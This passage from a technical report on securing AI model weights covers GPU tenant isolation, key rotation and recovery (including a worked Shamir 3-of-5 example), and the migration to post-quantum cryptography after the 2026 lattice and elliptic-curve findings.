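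Google added random text to the names in March 2026 and an ownership check in April. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw. Checking the victim's signature before loading the model would have prevented the swap, but moving the victim's keys to an HSM wouldn't have.

Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its Containers service could expose data left on a disk by earlier customers' programs. Encrypting each program's disk space under a new key and destroying that key when the program ends could have helped, because the next tenant could then recover only ciphertext. One key for the whole disk wouldn't protect the leftover data, because the server would decrypt it automatically.

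A breach at Brev, an NVIDIA service that gives developers access to GPUs, involved key storage more directly. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports 16 days of unauthorized activity and no evidence of misuse. The SSH keys give access to customers' virtual machines. An HSM could have stopped an intruder from copying them for later use.

### A GPU for each tenant

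Giving each tenant its own GPU removes the risks of shared batches and caches. Providers can also divide one GPU among tenants. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each tenant a fixed share of the memory and processing units, and NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines use the same GPU.

Neither method is available in the confidential configuration that NVIDIA has validated for its RTX Pro 6000 server GPUs. Each confidential virtual machine gets one whole GPU. That can waste a lot of memory. A model with eight billion weights stored at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB of the GPU's roughly 102 GB.

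When several tenants share a model inside one trusted execution environment (TEE), the TEE protects them from the infrastructure operator, but only the serving software keeps them separate from each other.

| Arrangement | What separates tenants on the GPU | Available in NVIDIA's validated confidential configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model and batches | Serving software | Yes |
| MIG | Hardware divisions in the GPU | No |
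| vGPU | NVIDIA's virtualization software | No |
| One whole GPU per tenant | Separate GPUs | Yes |

The extra cost of a dedicated GPU depends mostly on how much of the time it would sit idle. Suppose 40 tenants each need a GPU 5% of the time. Together they need two on average, and perhaps five to handle busy periods. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, each tenant pays about $2,190 a month for a dedicated GPU, or about $274 for an equal share of the five.

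Protected mode can widen the gap. In tests by Schambach and colleagues, it reduced throughput less as batches grew from one request to 64. A tenant with its own GPU will usually have smaller batches than a shared service, so it may lose more throughput.

A cheaper compromise is to give each tenant the whole GPU in turn and clear its memory between tenants. At the transfer speeds Asad and Grunseid measured in protected mode, loading a 16 GB model takes about 1.6 to 4.6 seconds, plus the time to start and attest the virtual machine. This delay is acceptable for overnight document processing but too long for a chatbot that switches tenants every few seconds.

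Dedicated GPUs may still share a server or network with other tenants' machines. Jain and colleagues cite the TunnelS attack, in which someone who controlled another machine's drivers copied a GPU's memory during idle periods on its connection, without interrupting the model. A tenant might also attack the server through its own GPU. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes how researchers took full control of a host computer by causing errors in GPU memory, despite its error correction. They used a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, so the result doesn't show that the attack works on data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

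Tenants that only send prompts can usually share a model, with separate storage keys and caches for each tenant. A tenant that uploads its own code should at least have its own virtual machine, and a dedicated GPU may be worth the extra cost for a tenant with especially sensitive data.

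## Rotating, recovering and replacing keys

After a break-in, a model provider has to replace every key the intruder could have copied. Providers also replace keys on a schedule and when someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind them. The last reason became pressing in the week of November 30, 2026, when US officials urged the operators of classified systems to switch algorithms faster.

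Barker and Barker's guide, NIST SP 800-57, describes a key's life as a series of states. An active key can encrypt and decrypt. Once its owner deactivates it, it can still decrypt data but must not encrypt anything new. The owner can also suspend a key during an investigation, mark it as compromised, or destroy it. The guide's 2020 edition suggests encrypting with a symmetric key for at most two years and decrypting with it for up to three years after that.

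### New keys for fifty copies

Replacing a key is usually called rotation, but the term covers two different jobs. Suppose a provider stores its 2 TB model in 50 locations. Each copy has its own data encryption key (DEK), and one key encryption key (KEK) wraps all 50 DEKs.

To rotate the KEK, the provider rewraps each DEK:

*W′ = Wrap(new KEK, Unwrap(old KEK, W))*

The 50 DEKs total 1,600 bytes. AWS's KMS can do both steps in one command, so the DEK never leaves the service. The encrypted weights don't change.

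To rotate the DEKs, the provider has to decrypt and re-encrypt the weights themselves. This takes one core about 78 minutes per copy at the 860 megabytes a second estimated earlier. The provider can do this in each location, or do it once and send the result to the other 49.

| | New KEK | New DEKs, one per location | One new DEK, file sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to re-encrypt | 1,600 bytes | 100 TB | 2 TB |
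| Processor time | Negligible | About 65 core-hours | About 1.3 core-hours |
| Data sent between locations | Almost none | Almost none | 98 TB |
| Places that handle readable weights | None | 50 | 1 |

The processor time costs a few dollars at typical cloud prices. Sending 98 TB at an assumed 2 cents a gigabyte costs about $2,000, and takes 22 hours if the copies go one at a time over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Both methods also need up to 100 TB of extra storage until the last server has switched to the new files. Sending out one file is safer during the work because only one machine handles readable weights, but afterwards one leaked DEK can decrypt all 50 copies.

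Automatic rotation in a cloud KMS leaves existing DEKs wrapped under the old key material. A provider that suspects a leak therefore has to rewrap the DEKs itself and delete every old *W*, including those in backups.

A DEK that encrypts a model once stays far below the usage limits of AES-GCM, so there is little reason to re-encrypt a stored model every year. Using a new DEK for each release is usually enough. Rotating the KEK takes little work, and doing it regularly gives staff practice for an emergency.

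### When the old key has already leaked

Suppose an intruder copies one of the encrypted files in March and its DEK in June. In July the provider discovers the break-in and re-encrypts all 50 copies. Unlike a stolen password, which becomes useless once the company changes it, the stolen DEK still decrypts the intruder's file, which contains a complete model with the same weights as the new files.

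| What the intruder has | Does a new KEK help? | Do new DEKs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Old KEK only | Yes, if the provider rewraps the DEKs and deletes every old *W* | Yes, if the new KEK wraps them |
| Old KEK and *W* | No, because the intruder can unwrap the DEK | Yes, if the provider deletes every old encrypted file first |
| DEK only | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| DEK and the encrypted file | No | No |

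In the middle two rows, one forgotten copy among the 50 would defeat the re-encryption. A provider needs an inventory of its copies before an emergency, because an intruder may search old storage accounts more patiently than the provider's staff do.

Withdrawing a key also leaves the weights in place on servers that have already loaded them. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers that each restart once every 30 days, if the provider only disables the KEK, about 667 servers will still have the weights in memory ten days later. An intruder who controls one of those servers doesn't need the key. The provider should first block new key releases so that a compromised server can't load the model again. It then has to stop or restart the suspect servers, starting with any the intruder may have reached.

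### Backups and a 3-of-5 recovery key

To guard against losing a KEK, a provider can have its HSM export a copy wrapped under a backup key that only another approved HSM can use. The provider must then protect the backup key, and many providers split it among custodians using Shamir's secret sharing.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with small numbers. Let the secret be 42, and let all results wrap around at the prime 97. The HSM picks two random numbers, 15 and 8, and forms the curve

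*f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x² (mod 97)*

It gives each of five custodians one value:

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 65 | 7 | 62 | 36 | 26 |

Suppose custodians 2, 3 and 4 meet to restore a backup. A standard formula for finding a curve from three points gives

*f(0) = 6 × 7 − 8 × 62 + 3 × 36 = −346*

Adding 97 four times gives 42, the secret. Custodians 2 and 3 alone couldn't rule out a secret of 10, for example, because the curve 10 + 74*x* + 35*x*² also gives them the shares 7 and 62. A real HSM does the same with a prime of at least 256 bits.

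Requiring more pieces to recover a key makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. Suppose that, over the life of a model, each piece has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, and that these events are independent.

| Pieces needed | Thief obtains enough | Owner loses too many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
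| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The real odds are worse, because losses tend to happen at the same time. Three custodians may work in the same building or leave in the same round of layoffs. Keeping the pieces in different cities and rehearsing a recovery once a year both help.

For most commercial models, a 3-of-5 recovery key is a sensible choice, since losing the model would be a disaster and a thief who got the key would still need the encrypted weights. RAND rules out recovery at SL5. That is reasonable for a model whose theft would be worse than its loss, though the owner should be prepared to train it again if the key is lost.

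AWS can wait 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, and Azure can wait 7 to 90. This leaves time to cancel a mistaken deletion if someone notices the problem quickly, for example when a server fails to restart. It helps much less with an archived model that nobody opens for a year. Before deleting an old KEK, a provider should look for every *W* that depends on it, then leave the key disabled for several months.

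### Which keys a quantum computer threatens

Some keys need replacing even if nobody has stolen them. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer calculate an RSA private key from the public one. The same approach would also break elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter and now more common. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do either.

AES is much less exposed. The best general quantum method for guessing a 256-bit key, Grover's search, still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, most of them one after another. AI has not changed this so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires, but it affects no production system.

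| Use in a model deployment | What an attacker could do | Works on old recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a DEK to a machine's public key | Recover the DEK | Yes |
| Setting up a network session | Read the keys, prompts and outputs sent over it | Yes |
| Signing attestation reports | Impersonate an approved machine | No |
| Signing models | Pass off an altered model as genuine | No |
| Encrypting weights or wrapping DEKs with AES-256 | Nothing practical | No |

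NIST published replacements in 2024. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes signatures. To send a DEK with ML-KEM, the sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a fresh secret *s* and a ciphertext *c*:

*(s, c) = Encapsulate(public key)*

*E = Wrap(s, DEK)*

The recipient recovers *s* from *c* with the private key, then unwraps the DEK. A hybrid scheme also runs an older method and derives the wrapping key from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods.

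### Storing stolen weights for later

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait for a way to read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Woollacott (2026), in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats*, calls it a leading concern for security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this.

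For model weights, the thief needs to record both the encrypted file and the message in which a key service sent the DEK to a server loading the model. The file and its wrapped DEK are not enough, because AES-256 protects both. But if an RSA or elliptic-curve key protected the message, the thief could one day recover the DEK from it and decrypt the file. With 2,048-bit RSA, the encrypted DEK is only 256 bytes, so monitoring for a 2 TB download would miss it. The infrastructure operator usually carries the message, so it can record it without breaking in.

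The potential damage is greater with Azure's secure key release, because the recorded message may contain a KEK and so eventually expose every DEK encrypted with it.

How much this matters depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that data is at risk if

*L + M > Q*

where *L* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *M* the years needed to change algorithms, and *Q* the years until someone can break the old ones. If a model's weights are worth protecting for five years and the change takes three, a break within eight years is a problem. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, whereas most people don't. Commercial weights probably lose most of their value within a few years as better models appear. A model that could help someone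 build a weapon may stay dangerous for much longer, and medical records in customers' prompts can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

### The lattice results of November 30

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys smaller. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this pattern.

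CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, explains what the attack changes. Its running time for a lattice with components of size *n* grows like

*n^O(log n)*

if the number of components stays fixed. That is much slower growth than cryptographers expected. Leaving out constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n^(log n)* from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an exponential cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

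The attack's constants make it useless today. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the older attacks still need far less computation. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding components, a kind of growth the new attack is poorly suited to. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

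The panel expects the attack to improve, though nobody knows whether it will ever work against the actual standards. It advises continuing the switch away from RSA and elliptic curves, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support, hybrids of algorithms based on different mathematics, and systems that let their owners replace an algorithm quickly. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organizations to speed up their plans.

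Model signing is one use where a provider can avoid structured lattices with little practical downside. NIST's third 2024 standard, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are 8 to 50 kilobytes and slow to make, which would be a problem for web traffic but hardly matters to a company that signs a few releases a year.

### An unnamed weakness in older algorithms

Two days after the lattice results, US agencies separately announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, for The Record. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new algorithms. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and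 Google, endorsed the guidance that day.

The next day Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

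The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves smaller than P-384 but doesn't list RSA. He infers that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA already preferred P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so its list might look the same without any new attack.

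Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds a detail that supports Valsorda's reading. NIST rates P-256 as about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA, yet the NSA's exception for older equipment allows the weaker 2,048-bit RSA and not P-256. Google's Chrome browser is also ending its trust in P-256 for certificates that sign other certificates, but still accepts 2,048-bit RSA for them. Valsorda's reading is probably right, but no agency has confirmed it, and the cost of an attack is unknown.

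Attestation is the most worrying case for model weights. Intel's SGX and TDX reports depend on P-256 signatures, whereas AMD and Amazon's Nitro sign theirs with P-384. If attackers could break P-256, they could calculate an Intel processor's private key from its certificate, without tapping memory as in TEE.fail. A list of approved chips wouldn't stop them, because they could choose a chip on the list. A provider that uses Intel servers could require a second signature on each key request, made with an ML-DSA key in an HSM at the data center.

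### Chips that outlive their algorithms

A hardware root of trust, the key and checking code that a manufacturer builds into a chip, is much harder to change than a web server's cryptography, which a company can update in an afternoon. If the first program a processor runs is in permanent memory and accepts only RSA signatures, no update can make it accept ML-DSA. Garrett notes that most Trusted Platform Modules more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. The NSA warns buyers that equipment without quantum-resistant protection may need costly replacement.

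A weak key in a hardware module can still be the better choice for now. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from such a module costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the module is still safer than a key on disk, whatever algorithm the disk key uses.

Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when no vulnerable root remains. A key broker that accepts both new chips with ML-DSA and old ones with P-256 is only as safe as the old ones, because a forger can pretend to be an old chip. The provider gets the benefit of the new chips only when its release policy stops accepting the last old chip model. A server with old chips bought in 2026 and kept for six years would delay that until 2032.

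### Deadlines and products

The official dates mostly bind governments and their suppliers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). An executive order from June 2026 sets earlier dates for sensitive federal systems. The nearest deadline, January 1, comes from CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

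| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Suppliers of US national security systems | New purchases must follow CNSA 2.0, with some exceptions |
| 2030 | US federal high-value and high-impact systems | Quantum-resistant key establishment |
| End of 2030 | Highest-priority UK systems | Migration complete |
| 2031 | US federal high-value and high-impact systems | Quantum-resistant signatures |
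| 2035 | US federal agencies | Migration complete |

Support for post-quantum algorithms is uneven across key services. AWS's KMS has offered ML-DSA signing keys since June 2025, and callers can protect their connection to it with a hybrid key exchange that includes ML-KEM. Google Cloud's KMS introduced previews of both algorithms during 2025. Thales added both to its Luna HSMs that year in firmware 7.9, and Entrust added them to its nShield HSMs in firmware 13.8. Buyers should check whether the FIPS 140-3 certificate covers the new firmware. Microsoft has put both algorithms in its general cryptographic library, but that alone doesn't let Key Vault customers create keys for them.

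A provider that keeps its KEK as an AES-256 key in one of these services doesn't need to replace it. It should start with the connections that carry DEKs, because an attacker can store any message sent the old way to decrypt later. The NSA now accepts the most common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, despite its earlier preference for ML-KEM alone. If Valsorda is right, the X25519 half adds little protection, and a hybrid with P-384 would be a better hedge against new lattice attacks. The provider can update signatures next, starting by re-signing every model still in use with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA while it can still be sure which files are genuine.

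The new connections don't protect a DEK that was already sent over an old one. Once the new connections are in place, the provider should re-encrypt its most sensitive models under new DEKs and delete the old files. This will stop an attacker who recorded the old key but has not yet copied the weights.
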